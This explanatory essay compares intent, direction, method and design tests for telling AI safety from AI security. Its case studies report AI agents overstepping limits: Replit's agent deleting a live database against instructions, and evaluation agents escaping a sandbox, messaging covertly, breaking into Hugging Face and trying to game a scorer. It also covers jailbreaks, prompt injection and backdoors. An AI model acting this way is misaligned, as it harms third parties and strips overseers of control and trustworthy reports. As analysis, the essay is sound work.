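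Lin and colleagues' two formal definitions are narrower than the intent test because each adds a second condition. Unintended harm counts under safety only if it falls on individuals, environments or institutions, and an intentional attack counts under security only if it targets the system's data, algorithms or operations. The fraudster who writes to bank customers from an ordinary account falls outside safety because he intends the harm, and outside security because he attacks nothing in the chatbot. But when Lin and colleagues list the concerns that chatbots raise, they put intentional misuse under security, as the intent test does.

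But intent is often hard to establish. Suppose the hospital's assistant refuses to write a prescription, and the patient tries again, adding that his doctor has already agreed. He may be lying, or he may be telling the truth and the assistant misinterpreted his request. Rescorla points out that AI systems sometimes refuse harmless requests, which gives honest users a reason to rephrase and insist. Some users also don't know what limits the designers meant to impose. The liar and the honest patient type the same words and get the same prescription, yet the intent test classifies the liar's case as a security failure and the honest patient's as a safety failure. A teenager who provokes the assistant for fun is hard to classify either way.

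Other failures have both a careless cause and a deliberate one. The hospital might leave a known hole in its software open for a year before a thief uses it. In their slides, Lin and colleagues partly address this problem with an "intent spectrum" that runs from hardware failure, through biased training and poor maintenance, to the exploitation of known bugs and then targeted attacks. A spectrum helps with degrees of intent, such as the difference between a prank and a plot. It helps less with the hospital's software, because the hospital's carelessness and the thief's attack belong at different points, and it doesn't help when nobody knows what the user wanted.

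A better reply is to apply the intent test before anything goes wrong. Qi and colleagues recommend judging safeguards separately with and without an adversary, and they ask red teamers to state which they have in mind. A tester can measure how the assistant responds to patients who rephrase in good faith, and then to someone determined to get a prescription, without having to infer any real user's intent. The test works well for sorting this kind of planned work, but less well for an investigator who has to label a past prescription.

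Anyone applying the test also has to decide whose intentions count. Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as adversaries, and they class misaligned objectives as a safety problem. They would therefore call it a safety failure if an AI agent got round its operator's restrictions because it had acquired the wrong goal, however deliberate its behaviour looked. Someone who treats the agent itself as an adversary could apply the same test and call it a security failure.

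### The direction test

Under the direction test, safety is about the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings do to the system. Khlaaf and Qi et al. both draw the line this way.

Their reasoning starts from what needs protecting. To protect the hospital's patients, an analyst lists the ways the assistant could hurt them, such as wrong doses or a missed emergency, while protecting the assistant means listing the ways into it, such as a stolen password or a planted web page. Khlaaf adds that these lists come from different procedures. Security engineers use threat modelling, which sets out who might attack a system and how. She considers it a poor way to find the harm a system does when nobody interferes with it, and prefers safety engineering's risk assessments for that. If a label should tell an analyst which procedure to start with, it has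 to follow the direction of the harm.

Khlaaf applies this reasoning to the red teaming of language models. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers have mostly used the term for getting a model to produce harmful outputs and updating the model later. Khlaaf classes this as safety work because it explores the harm a model might do, even though the testers behave like attackers. She thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a better name.

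Qi and colleagues use the direction test to explain a dispute about jailbreaks in which the two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a jailbreak matters. Critics of jailbreak research say that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making instructions are too naive to be of practical use, so the jailbreak endangers nobody. That may well be right as a claim about safety. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is itself an important part of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure whether or not the answer is useful. Studying the guardrail separately also prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers could do real damage.

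An analyst can apply the direction test without knowing anyone's motives, which is its main advantage over the intent test. How far this advantage goes depends on how security is defined. Khlaaf says that security deals with "often-adversarial" agents or conditions, so damage from a burst pipe in the server room can count as a security matter. Qi and colleagues describe security as protection from malicious outsiders, which excludes the pipe. *AI Safety vs AI Security in LLM Applications*, by Promptfoo, a company that sells testing tools, mixes the tests more openly. It first says that safety protects people from a model's behaviour and security protects the system and its data from adversaries, but then says that harm is a security matter if an attacker makes the model cause it. If an attacker makes a hospital's assistant give a patient a wrong dose, this is a safety failure under the first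 rule and a security failure under the second.

Cases like this one are the main difficulty for the direction test, because the harm travels in both directions. The attacker damages the assistant by overriding its instructions, and the assistant then harms the patient. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hijacked self-driving car that crashes. The order is reversed in another of their examples, where an AI system has a predictable bias, which is a safety flaw, and a propagandist learns to exploit it.

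Qi and colleagues accept that such chains exist and divide them into steps. They count the attacker's change to the assistant's instructions as a security failure and the wrong dose as a safety failure. They add that the second step doesn't always follow from the first, since a pharmacist may catch the error before the patient takes anything. This reply is useful because it shows an engineer two places to intervene. But it gives no single label for the whole incident, so a hospital that sends safety incidents to one team and security incidents to another would have to send this one to both.

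The reply also depends on everyone agreeing where the system ends. Suppose the assistant reveals one patient's records to another patient. If the records are part of the system, the leak harms the system and is a security matter. But the leak also embarrasses the first patient, who is outside the system, and an analyst who focuses on that harm would call it a safety matter. Khlaaf lists privacy among the concerns that safety and security share. The direction test won't give consistent answers about privacy until somebody has defined the system's boundary.

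### The method test

The method test classifies work as safety if the work measures how often failures occur in expected use, and as security if it looks for the worst an attacker can achieve. Qi and colleagues connect this difference to two mathematical problems.

Let x be an input, such as a patient's question, and let θ (theta) stand for everything about the model that its developer can adjust. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, a number that says how bad the model's answer to x is. A perfect answer has a loss of zero. The safety problem is then:

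minimise over θ: the expected value of L(θ, x), where x is drawn from D

D is the distribution of ordinary inputs, which describes how likely each question is to come up. The expected value is an average that gives common questions more weight than rare ones. The developer adjusts the model so that its answers do as little harm as possible on average across the questions people normally ask. The developer doesn't know D exactly, so machine learning instead reduces the average loss on a sample drawn from it, as *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) explains.

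The security problem replaces the average with a maximum:

minimise over θ: the largest value of L(θ, x), where x is any input in A

A is the set of inputs that an attacker can choose, regardless of how often an ordinary user would type them. In this minimax problem, the attacker picks the input that does the most damage, and the developer adjusts the model to make that damage as small as possible.

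The two problems can have different solutions. Here are two imaginary assistants, with a loss of 1 for a slightly wrong answer and 1,000 for a fatal dose:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Answers 1 ordinary question in 100 slightly wrongly | Gives a fatal dose in reply to 1 ordinary question in 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss per question | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Largest loss | 1 | 1,000 |

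Assistant B has the lower expected loss but a much higher maximum loss. Qi and colleagues remark that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million. Honest patients will set off B's fault about once in a million questions. An attacker who discovers the wording can send that question at will, causing a loss of 1,000 each time. The low accident rate depends as much on how patients usually word their questions as on the assistant, so it doesn't apply to the attacker.

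This remark is the main premise for the method test. Ordinary use is fairly stable, so a large sample of past questions is a reasonable guide to future ones. Past attacks are a weaker guide because attackers adapt to new defences. The method test follows if we also accept that work requiring different calculations and evidence is different work.

The evidence does differ. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a tester can estimate an average fairly from a random sample, but has to search for a maximum. If the search finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search was poor. They tried stronger attacks on five published defences for image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. Where the usual attacks had got stuck, one of theirs made small random changes to a picture and used the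 results to work out which further changes would lead to an error. Under attack, the accuracy of four defences fell to 10% or less. One of the four had scored 75% against the attack in its original evaluation, but scored zero against the stronger one. The fifth defence, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures, stayed close to its original 47%.

A good security result therefore depends on how capable the testers were. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers will largely discount a defence once somebody finds one attack that gets past it. Safety researchers have no reason to discount a measure that prevents most accidents. For example, a watermark, which is a hidden pattern that marks a text as machine-written, can be a worthwhile safety measure and a very weak security measure. It helps people identify such texts as long as nobody tries to remove it, but a determined opponent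 with enough information can reword the text until the pattern is gone.

Developers sometimes also have to choose between the two goals. Qi and colleagues cite research in which training a model against adversarial inputs improved its worst-case performance but made it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Someone who orders "a more robust assistant" without saying which goal matters might get one that gives honest patients more wrong answers.

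The method test can fail because safety engineers care about worst cases too. A reactor engineer who plans for the highest imaginable flood, for example, is using a worst case that involves no attacker. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, separates applications in which minimising average loss is enough from those in which safety matters and a low average "is not the complete story". For the latter, he recommends objectives that go beyond average accuracy, and human attention to difficult or rare examples. Uesato and colleagues explain that a model with a low expected loss may still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input, and that in some settings even one catastrophe is unacceptable. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) mentions finance and autonomous systems alongside security as areas where worst cases matter.

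Khlaaf raises a further problem with treating safety as a matter of frequency. Worn parts fail at random, so engineers can measure their failure rate, but software failures are systematic, meaning that a fault causes the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise, until somebody changes the design. She argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and won't uncover the design problems responsible. Safety engineers do set targets for how often a safety function may fail, but for software they try to meet them through stricter development methods, because they can't simply count breakdowns as they would with pumps.

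Security teams use likelihoods. Khlaaf names two scoring systems, DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, that are meant to measure the severity and likelihood of weaknesses, although she reports complaints that such scores are subjective. Attack tests often produce percentages as well. A tester writing in SecurityBrief US tried to manipulate 24 models set up as company chatbots and succeeded against every one, with success rates between a few per cent and well over 60%. On a strict worst-case view, all 24 models failed. Most buyers would still prefer the model that failed against only a few per cent of attacks, which makes sense because a harder target takes longer to attack and the attacker may go elsewhere.

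A defender of the method test can treat averages and worst cases as the two ends of a scale. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) develops a method for the middle of that scale. It requires models to withstand most, but not all, possible disturbances to an input, which avoids some of the drawbacks of preparing for extremely unusual ones. A scale describes current practice better than two separate categories do, but it doesn't show where safety stops and security starts, which is what the test was meant to establish.

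A defender of the method test could also define security more narrowly, as the study of worst cases in which an opponent adapts to the defence. The flood in the reactor engineer's plan wouldn't count, however large, because a flood doesn't look for a gap in the sea wall as an attacker would. This definition preserves most of the method test's results, but it makes them depend on whether there is an opponent, which is close to the criterion the intent test already uses.

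### The design test

Under the design test, a harm is a safety matter if it can occur while the system works as designed, and a security matter if someone has to subvert the design first. The test is popular with practitioners. Knostic, a company that sells AI security products, applies it by telling security leaders to ask what happens "when the system behaves exactly as designed".

The test is useful because it identifies who can fix the problem. If harm follows from the decision about what the assistant may do and for whom, stronger defenses won't prevent it, and somebody has to change the decision. Knostic observes that a well-defended system with a bad objective will pursue that objective more reliably. If the decision was sound and an intruder got around it, the hospital can keep its plans for the assistant but needs to make such intrusions harder. The test also fits Khlaaf's account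 of safety engineering, which looks for hazards in systems that meet their specifications.

Knostic's wording leaves out accidental malfunctions. If a programming error makes the assistant confuse milligrams with micrograms, it isn't working as designed and nobody has attacked it, so it fits neither half of the test. NHIMG, which also writes for security teams, says that AI safety prevents harmful behaviour even when a system functions as designed. The word "even" implies that safety covers malfunctions too.

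A harder problem is that nobody fully specifies how a trained model will behave. Programmers write ordinary software as rules, so a reader can check what the program does against them. A model's behaviour comes from training. In Khlaaf's words, the design of such a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Rescorla writes that even the designers can't reliably predict what a model will do with a new input, including one very similar to its training inputs, and that many models answer the same question differently on different occasions. If the assistant recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, an engineer may find no instruction that required or prohibited the recommendation, and it is then unclear what "as designed" could mean.

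Jailbreaks show the same problem from the attacker's side. Rescorla cites researchers who got a variety of models to answer forbidden requests by putting the requests into verse. One could say that the researchers subverted the design, because the developers had trained the models to refuse, or equally that the models worked normally, because they continued a text in the way their training had made likely. Knostic similarly concedes that as AI agents plan and use tools on their own, it becomes harder to distinguish a system that did what it was designed to do from one that somebody had learned to steer.

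A defender of the design test can reply that "design" should mean the written rules for the whole product, not the model's internal workings. If the hospital writes down that the assistant doesn't prescribe, a patient who uses a poem to get a prescription from it has defeated the design, whatever the model was doing internally. Khlaaf's "operational design domain", a description of operating conditions, is roughly this kind of document. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where the document might permit a car to drive itself on motorways in clear weather but not on city streets or in a storm.

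This makes the test usable where the document is specific. The test helps less with anything the document doesn't mention, which could be a great deal for a general-purpose assistant. If the hospital never considered patients who ask about herbal remedies, the rules can't show whether a harmful answer about one was part of the design. How good the test's results are will depend on how thoroughly somebody has thought about the product beforehand.

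### Where the intent and direction tests conflict

The intent and direction tests use the same two axes that the SEMA framework uses for infrastructure. Crossing them for AI gives four cells:

| | Nobody intended the harm | Somebody intended the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system harms its surroundings | The assistant gives an honest patient a wrong dose. Intent test: safety. Direction test: safety. | A fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters to bank customers. Intent test: security. Direction test: safety. |
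| The surroundings harm the system | A burst pipe ruins the servers that run the assistant. Intent test: safety. Direction test: security. | A rival breaks in and copies the model's weights. Intent test: security. Direction test: security. |

The tests agree on the wrong dose and on the stolen weights. Most textbook examples of AI safety and AI security resemble one of these two, which may be why people can use different tests for a long time without noticing. Read literally, Lin and colleagues' formal definitions cover only these two cells, because each definition combines a condition about intent with a condition about who or what is harmed.

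Misuse falls in the top right cell. The intent test makes the fraudster's letters a security matter because he acts on purpose, but the direction test makes them a safety matter because they harm bank customers and not the chatbot. Guarding the chatbot's files and passwords would do nothing for the customers, which suggests that this isn't a job for the people who protect the system. But the fraudster will change his requests when the developer starts to block them, and security specialists have more experience with opponents who do that. Qi and colleagues conclude that fighting malicious use takes both kinds of work. They regard training a model to refuse harmful requests as safety, and defending those refusals against people who try to get round them as security.

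Accidental damage to the system falls in the bottom left cell. Under the direction test, in Khlaaf's wording, the burst pipe is a security matter because a condition in the environment has harmed the system. Under the intent test it is a safety matter, and the slides by Lin and colleagues place hardware failure at the safety end of their spectrum. Under Qi and colleagues' wording it is neither, because there is no malicious outsider and the assistant hasn't hurt anyone. That changes if patients are harmed because the assistant is unavailable when they need it.

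These conflicts can leave a gap even when a buyer pays for both kinds of work. Suppose the hospital orders a safety assessment from a firm that uses the intent test and a security assessment from a firm that uses the direction test. The safety firm leaves out misuse because it is intentional, and the security firm leaves it out because it doesn't harm the system. Both firms can reasonably include the burst pipe, so the hospital may pay twice for the same work. If the firms swapped tests, both would cover misuse and neither would cover the pipe.

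## Cases that the tests sort differently

The table applies the four tests to six cases. Tay, Replit and Hugging Face are real incidents, and the other rows describe common kinds of attack. The method test sorts kinds of work, not incidents, so its column gives the kind of testing that would probably have revealed the problem beforehand: repeated trials of expected use (safety) or a search for the worst an attacker can achieve (security).

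| Case | Intent test | Direction test | Method test | Design test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets harmful instructions | Security | Security for the broken guardrail, safety for any harm to the public | Security | Security |
| Text planted by an attacker makes an assistant leak data | Security | Security if the data belong to the system, safety if they don't | Security | Security |
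| Curious users push Microsoft's chatbot Tay into abuse (2016) | Unclear | Safety for the abuse, security for what users did to Tay | Either | Safety |
| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database (2025) | Safety | Safety, or no label if the database is part of the system | Safety | No label, or safety if the agent's access was part of the design |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security | Security | Security |
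| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (2026) | Safety if only people can intend harm, otherwise security | Safety from OpenAI's side, security from Hugging Face's | Both | Depends on whether an agent can subvert a design |

### Stolen weights and leaked data

Only the theft gets the same label from all four tests. The thief acts on purpose, comes from outside, takes something from the system and has to defeat its access controls. Testers would have to look for a way in as the thief does, because asking the model ordinary questions would not reveal one, however many they asked.

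The tests no longer agree if an engineer instead posts the weights on a public page by mistake. Under the intent test, the loss is a safety matter. The direction test is hard to apply because nothing outside the system caused the loss. The developer would probably still call its security team, who would take the page down and try to find out who had downloaded the file.

Prompt injection is nearly as clear. Suppose the hospital's assistant reads a web page containing an attacker's text and, as a result, sends out a patient's record. The attacker caused this on purpose by overriding the hospital's instructions, so it is a security matter under both the intent and design tests. Under the direction test, it is a security matter only if the record counts as part of the system, and privacy cases raise the same problem.

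Lin and colleagues also class prompt injection as a security matter, but they identify a safety weakness that makes it easier. A model can follow untrusted instructions too readily because its developer gave it poorly chosen objectives. The leak then has two causes, the attacker's text and the model's weakness, and the developer could reduce leaks by working on either. The security label fits the attack well enough, but it could lead the hospital to overlook the people who train the model.

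### The dispute about jailbreaks

Suppose a user gets past a chatbot's guardrails and receives instructions for building a bomb. Under the intent and design tests, this is a security matter because the user acted deliberately and against the developer's rules. The direction test divides the event into damage to the guardrail and harm to the public. That division underlies a dispute over jailbreak research. Critics of the research think a jailbreak is harmless if the answer it produces is impractical, while security researchers count the broken guardrail as a failure in itself.

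Qi and colleagues describe the contest between people who break guardrails and people who defend them as a self-contained "security game", which researchers can study without knowing what effect any particular answer would have in the world. They regard this kind of abstraction as fundamental to security thinking.

The critics fairly reply that security engineers also rank weaknesses by how much damage they could do, and that a flaw exposing nothing of value isn't an emergency. Calling the guardrail "critical" assumes that its failure could cause harm.

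Qi and colleagues argue that jailbreaks will matter as models become more capable, so developers should learn to protect guardrails now. This is reasonable because the critics' premise that jailbroken answers are useless applied only to particular models at a particular time. The biological-weapons tests that Bengio and colleagues describe weaken that premise but don't refute it, since they failed to rule out a danger but did not show that a jailbroken answer works.

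Developers also have a practical reason to start early. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a known flaw, the developer fixes it, and the fix opens a different weakness. A developer who waits until the answers are dangerous would have to go through the early rounds of that cycle when a successful attack could already produce dangerous answers.

The two sides can agree about any single jailbreak if testers report both whether the guardrail held and what the answer would have enabled somebody to do. If a patient talks a hospital's AI assistant into writing a prescription and every pharmacy rejects it, the guardrail has failed but nobody has been harmed. The two sides still disagree about how much money to spend on the guardrail, and calling the jailbreak a safety or a security problem can't settle that.

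### Tay and the Replit database

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Qi and colleagues use Tay as their example of casual users provoking a system for fun, while Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Tay's users could have included both pranksters and people with a plan. Applying the intent test would mean either sorting the messages user by user, which isn't practical, or giving the whole episode one label that is wrong for many of the people involved.

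The design test is easier to apply. Microsoft built Tay to learn from the people it talked to, and it did. Nobody had to break in, so the abuse is a safety matter under this test. That arguably holds even if Microsoft's design assumed friendlier users, because an assumption about the public is hard to count as part of a system.

The result of the method test depends largely on what counts as expected use. Some users of any public chatbot will try to provoke it, so a tester could treat provocation as normal and measure how often it succeeds. That measurement would become unreliable once users began sharing what worked. Within a day, they would be adapting to the chatbot as attackers do, even if most were only having fun.

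The Replit case has no attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a company that sells tools for building software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, even though he had told it to make no changes. Nobody wanted the data gone, so the intent test clearly classifies the case as "safety".

The direction test gives the same answer if the system is the agent and the database is part of its surroundings. If the system is Lemkin's whole application, including the agent and the database, then the system harmed itself, and neither the direction test nor the SEMA grid's second axis can classify that. The design test has a similar gap. The agent disobeyed an instruction, so it wasn't working as designed, but nobody had subverted it. One way to make the design test apply is to treat the deletion as a result of Replit's decision to design the agent with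 access to live data.

Replit responded by starting to separate its customers' test databases from their live ones. Security engineers would recognise the measure, because it also limits what an intruder could do with the agent's permissions. That overlap doesn't fit well with Lin and colleagues' premise that accidents and attacks need different remedies. The premise is probably truer of designing a message code than of granting access to a database.

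### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was responsible, and that it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the breach during an internal test.

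The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into its assigned target. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, the company had switched off some safeguards to find out how much the models could do. The company ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

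Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. An internal service was meant to supply them with software, but from 8 July they used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. By 10 July they had found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

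METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how many agents took part. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack once it was under way.

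METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out what the flags were. They had also read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and reject any obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to make a false solution pass as genuine, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

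METR supports this conclusion with an AI-generated analysis of the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis could assign several motives to each agent. It found interest in the scorer in 97 agents, interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications closely.

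OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Its technical report says the agents tried to cheat by finding answers online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a primary driver and also describes the agents' mistaken ideas about the scorer. The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, but it hardly affects the four tests, because in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, not to damage Hugging Face.

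The agents' reasoning shows that many recognised the limits they were crossing. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Some refused to take part. Others noted an ethical problem and carried on, one of them because the task was impossible and its "peers" were already doing it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

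METR's findings on numbers are stronger than its findings on motive. The investigators could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, and they checked how complete their records were. To assess motive, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They say Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details, although METR says no details important to the conclusions were removed without disclosure.

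### What each party called it

Hugging Face first described the event in security terms. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Under the intent test, the event would have changed from a security matter to a safety matter in five days, although the damage to Hugging Face's servers had not changed.

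OpenAI uses the language of both safety and security. Its technical report calls the models' actions "unintended", compares the agents' behaviour with coordinated attacks by human "threat actors", and has separate chapters on lessons for security and for alignment. Its shorter account calls the models' actions "misaligned" and the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. METR's title uses the term "hacking incident", and its text also uses "misalignment incidents". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, files his posts on the subject under "accidental-cyberattacks". That phrase would be a contradiction under the intent test, but it fairly describes what happened.

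The choice of vocabulary may have had practical consequences before the attack. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff closed the known way in, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped an earlier message board. These were sensible responses to an intrusion, but the tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI says that people responsible for the response had not understood what the messages between agents meant for alignment, even though another team had noticed such messages in late May. It doesn't blame the word "security" for this, and poor communication between teams may explain it just as well. Still, a team that classifies an event as an intrusion is likely to concentrate on finding and fixing the vulnerability, and may not ask why the model was looking for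 one.

The direction test doesn't give one answer for this event because it involved more than one system. It was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system was the models that harmed another company, and a security failure for Hugging Face, whose system was the platform that something outside broke into. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so in that part of the event OpenAI's system harmed itself.

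The method test points to both safety and security work. ExploitGym was a search for the most a model could achieve, and it exposed a failure that it wasn't designed to measure. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how often models attack infrastructure outside their task, which is safety work under the method test. OpenAI reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software of its public products. It also recommends that organisations use AI red teams to attack their own defences continuously, which is security work.

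Under the design test, a harm is a security matter only if someone subverted the design. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but the break-in came partly from qualities that OpenAI had deliberately trained into the research model, namely persistence and collaboration with other agents. It also came partly from some forms of cheating that OpenAI later found it had rewarded by mistake during training. Whether someone subverted the design depends on whether an AI agent counts as "someone", and the intent test raises the same question.

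### Whether an AI system can be an adversary

Lin and colleagues' definitions count only people and organisations as adversaries, which implies that an AI system can't be one. No person at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so on this view the break-in was an accident.

A burglar may have nothing against the householder, but he still intends to enter without permission. Similarly, the agents may have borne Hugging Face no ill will, but several wrote that they had no permission and continued. Lin and colleagues describe an adversary as someone who seeks to cause harm, disrupt operations or "achieve unauthorized objectives". If the agents had been human, they would easily have met that description.

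Someone who answers "no" therefore has to say that AI agents have no intentions in the relevant sense. This view has some merit, because when METR writes that agents "believed" and "hoped" things, the words may be shorthand for patterns in the text that the models produced. It is also hard to say who would hold the intention. OpenAI describes an agent that noted it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The intention could belong to the agent that hesitated, to the one that gave the order, or to the 700 agents together. The episode makes the intent test awkward to apply, but it doesn't show that the agents lacked intentions, since people also give way to pressure.

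Calling the agents the adversary also makes OpenAI look more like one of the victims and draws attention away from the people who made decisions. OpenAI had systems that monitor models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

People who answer "yes" take the defender's view, in which an adversary is anything that searches for gaps and changes its approach when a defence stops it. METR found that agents at both companies frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, though only rarely about deceiving people. Hugging Face's staff had to detect an intruder, lock it out and replace the credentials it had taken, as they would have with a criminal gang. OpenAI similarly tells organisations to stop assuming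 that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

Lin and colleagues argue that labels should follow remedies, which unexpectedly supports this answer. Measures against random faults would not have stopped these agents, just as Alice's checksum does not stop Eve. By that argument, the agents belong in the same category as Eve.

However, adaptation alone can't make a danger a security problem. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics, and hospitals treat resistant infections as a threat to patients' safety without supposing that the bacteria intend anything. Unlike bacteria, a model produces plans that people can read, but whether this amounts to intention is disputed. The comparison with a criminal gang is also incomplete, because a developer can retrain its model, which no security team can do to a gang. OpenAI, for example, plans to train its models to stop when a task is broken and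 to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

Some safety researchers now plan for untrusted models the way security engineers plan for insider threats, by assuming that the model may act against the people who run it. They can do this without deciding whether the model has intentions. That question is harder to avoid after an incident, when an investigator using the intent test has to label it a safety or a security incident and someone has to take responsibility.

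### Where each test fails

The intent test fails when nobody can find out what the people involved wanted, as with Tay, and when a system does something forbidden that no person chose, as at Hugging Face. It works for the Replit case only if everyone regards the deletion as a mistake. If the agent's records had shown that it deleted the database to conceal an earlier mistake, the argument about adversaries would have started with that case.

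The direction test fails when several systems are involved or when nobody has agreed where the system ends. It is quite reliable within one organisation that has drawn the boundary in advance. If two organisations each draw the boundary around themselves, the test can't give them a shared label. It also splits a jailbreak into two events, even when that isn't helpful.

The method test is hard to apply to these cases partly because it isn't about incidents. It works for planning a series of tests, but is unclear when hostile behaviour is part of normal use, as it was for Tay, or when the system under test starts looking for weaknesses by itself.

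The design test fails when a system does something nobody wanted even though nobody broke in. Replit's agent is the clearest example. The Hugging Face case is harder to classify because training had encouraged some of the behaviour that OpenAI's controls were supposed to contain.

The four tests are easiest to apply to a human thief, a category engineers had long before AI, and hardest to apply to an agent that has a goal, access to other systems and no human attacker behind it. An organisation that uses such agents can't rely on any one test to decide which team should respond. At OpenAI, for example, the security team that handled the outage on 5 July needed to know what another team had seen in May.

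## How research fields and funders divide the work

Universities and funding agencies have often assigned AI safety and AI security to different people, partly because the researchers who took up the two subjects started with different concerns.

### Where the two fields came from

Lin and colleagues trace AI safety to discussions from the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. Participants wanted to protect humanity from these machines and gave much less thought to security against hackers.

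Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, so in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* they wrote about accidents in ordinary machine learning. They describe an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. These accidents can happen without an attacker. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but find it impractical to check often. A system with the right objective can still go wrong if it learns from poor data.

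Security researchers started by studying what attackers could do. Qi and colleagues cite work on data poisoning from 2008 onwards and on evasion from 2013. The danger of such attacks is clearest when the model is itself used for security. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give the example of neural networks that look for intruders or malicious software, which fail if an intruder can deceive them.

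This second field took terms such as "adversary" and "vulnerability" from computer security, and some people still want to treat it as part of that field. Schneier's *Security Risks of AI* quotes Jim Dempsey, who helped organise a workshop whose report recommends that organisations handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity programmes. Dempsey accepts, however, that weaknesses in AI differ from ordinary software bugs.

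### Three early claims about how the fields relate

Amodei and colleagues kept security apart from accidents. They strongly supported work on security, but listed it near the end of their paper with privacy, fairness and other topics. A footnote distinguishes security, where a criminal attacks someone else's legitimate AI (for example, by fooling a face-recognition system), from "abuse", where a criminal uses their own AI to attack others (for example, by training it to break into websites). Both problems are now called "AI security", and both fell outside the paper's subject. The separation was looser than later summaries suggest, though, because the list is headed "Related Problems in Safety".

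Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues treated attacks as part of safety. They divided machine learning safety into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness includes resisting adversaries, monitoring includes searching for backdoors, and systemic safety includes defending against cyberattacks. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a face-recognition lock might open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

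John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-authored both papers, so the change of scope wasn't a dispute between two separate groups. Nicholas Carlini, who became a co-author in 2021, had already written with David Wagner about bypassing ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs. By 2025, Harding and Kirk-Giannini could list adversarial robustness among the subjects of AI safety without arguing for its inclusion.

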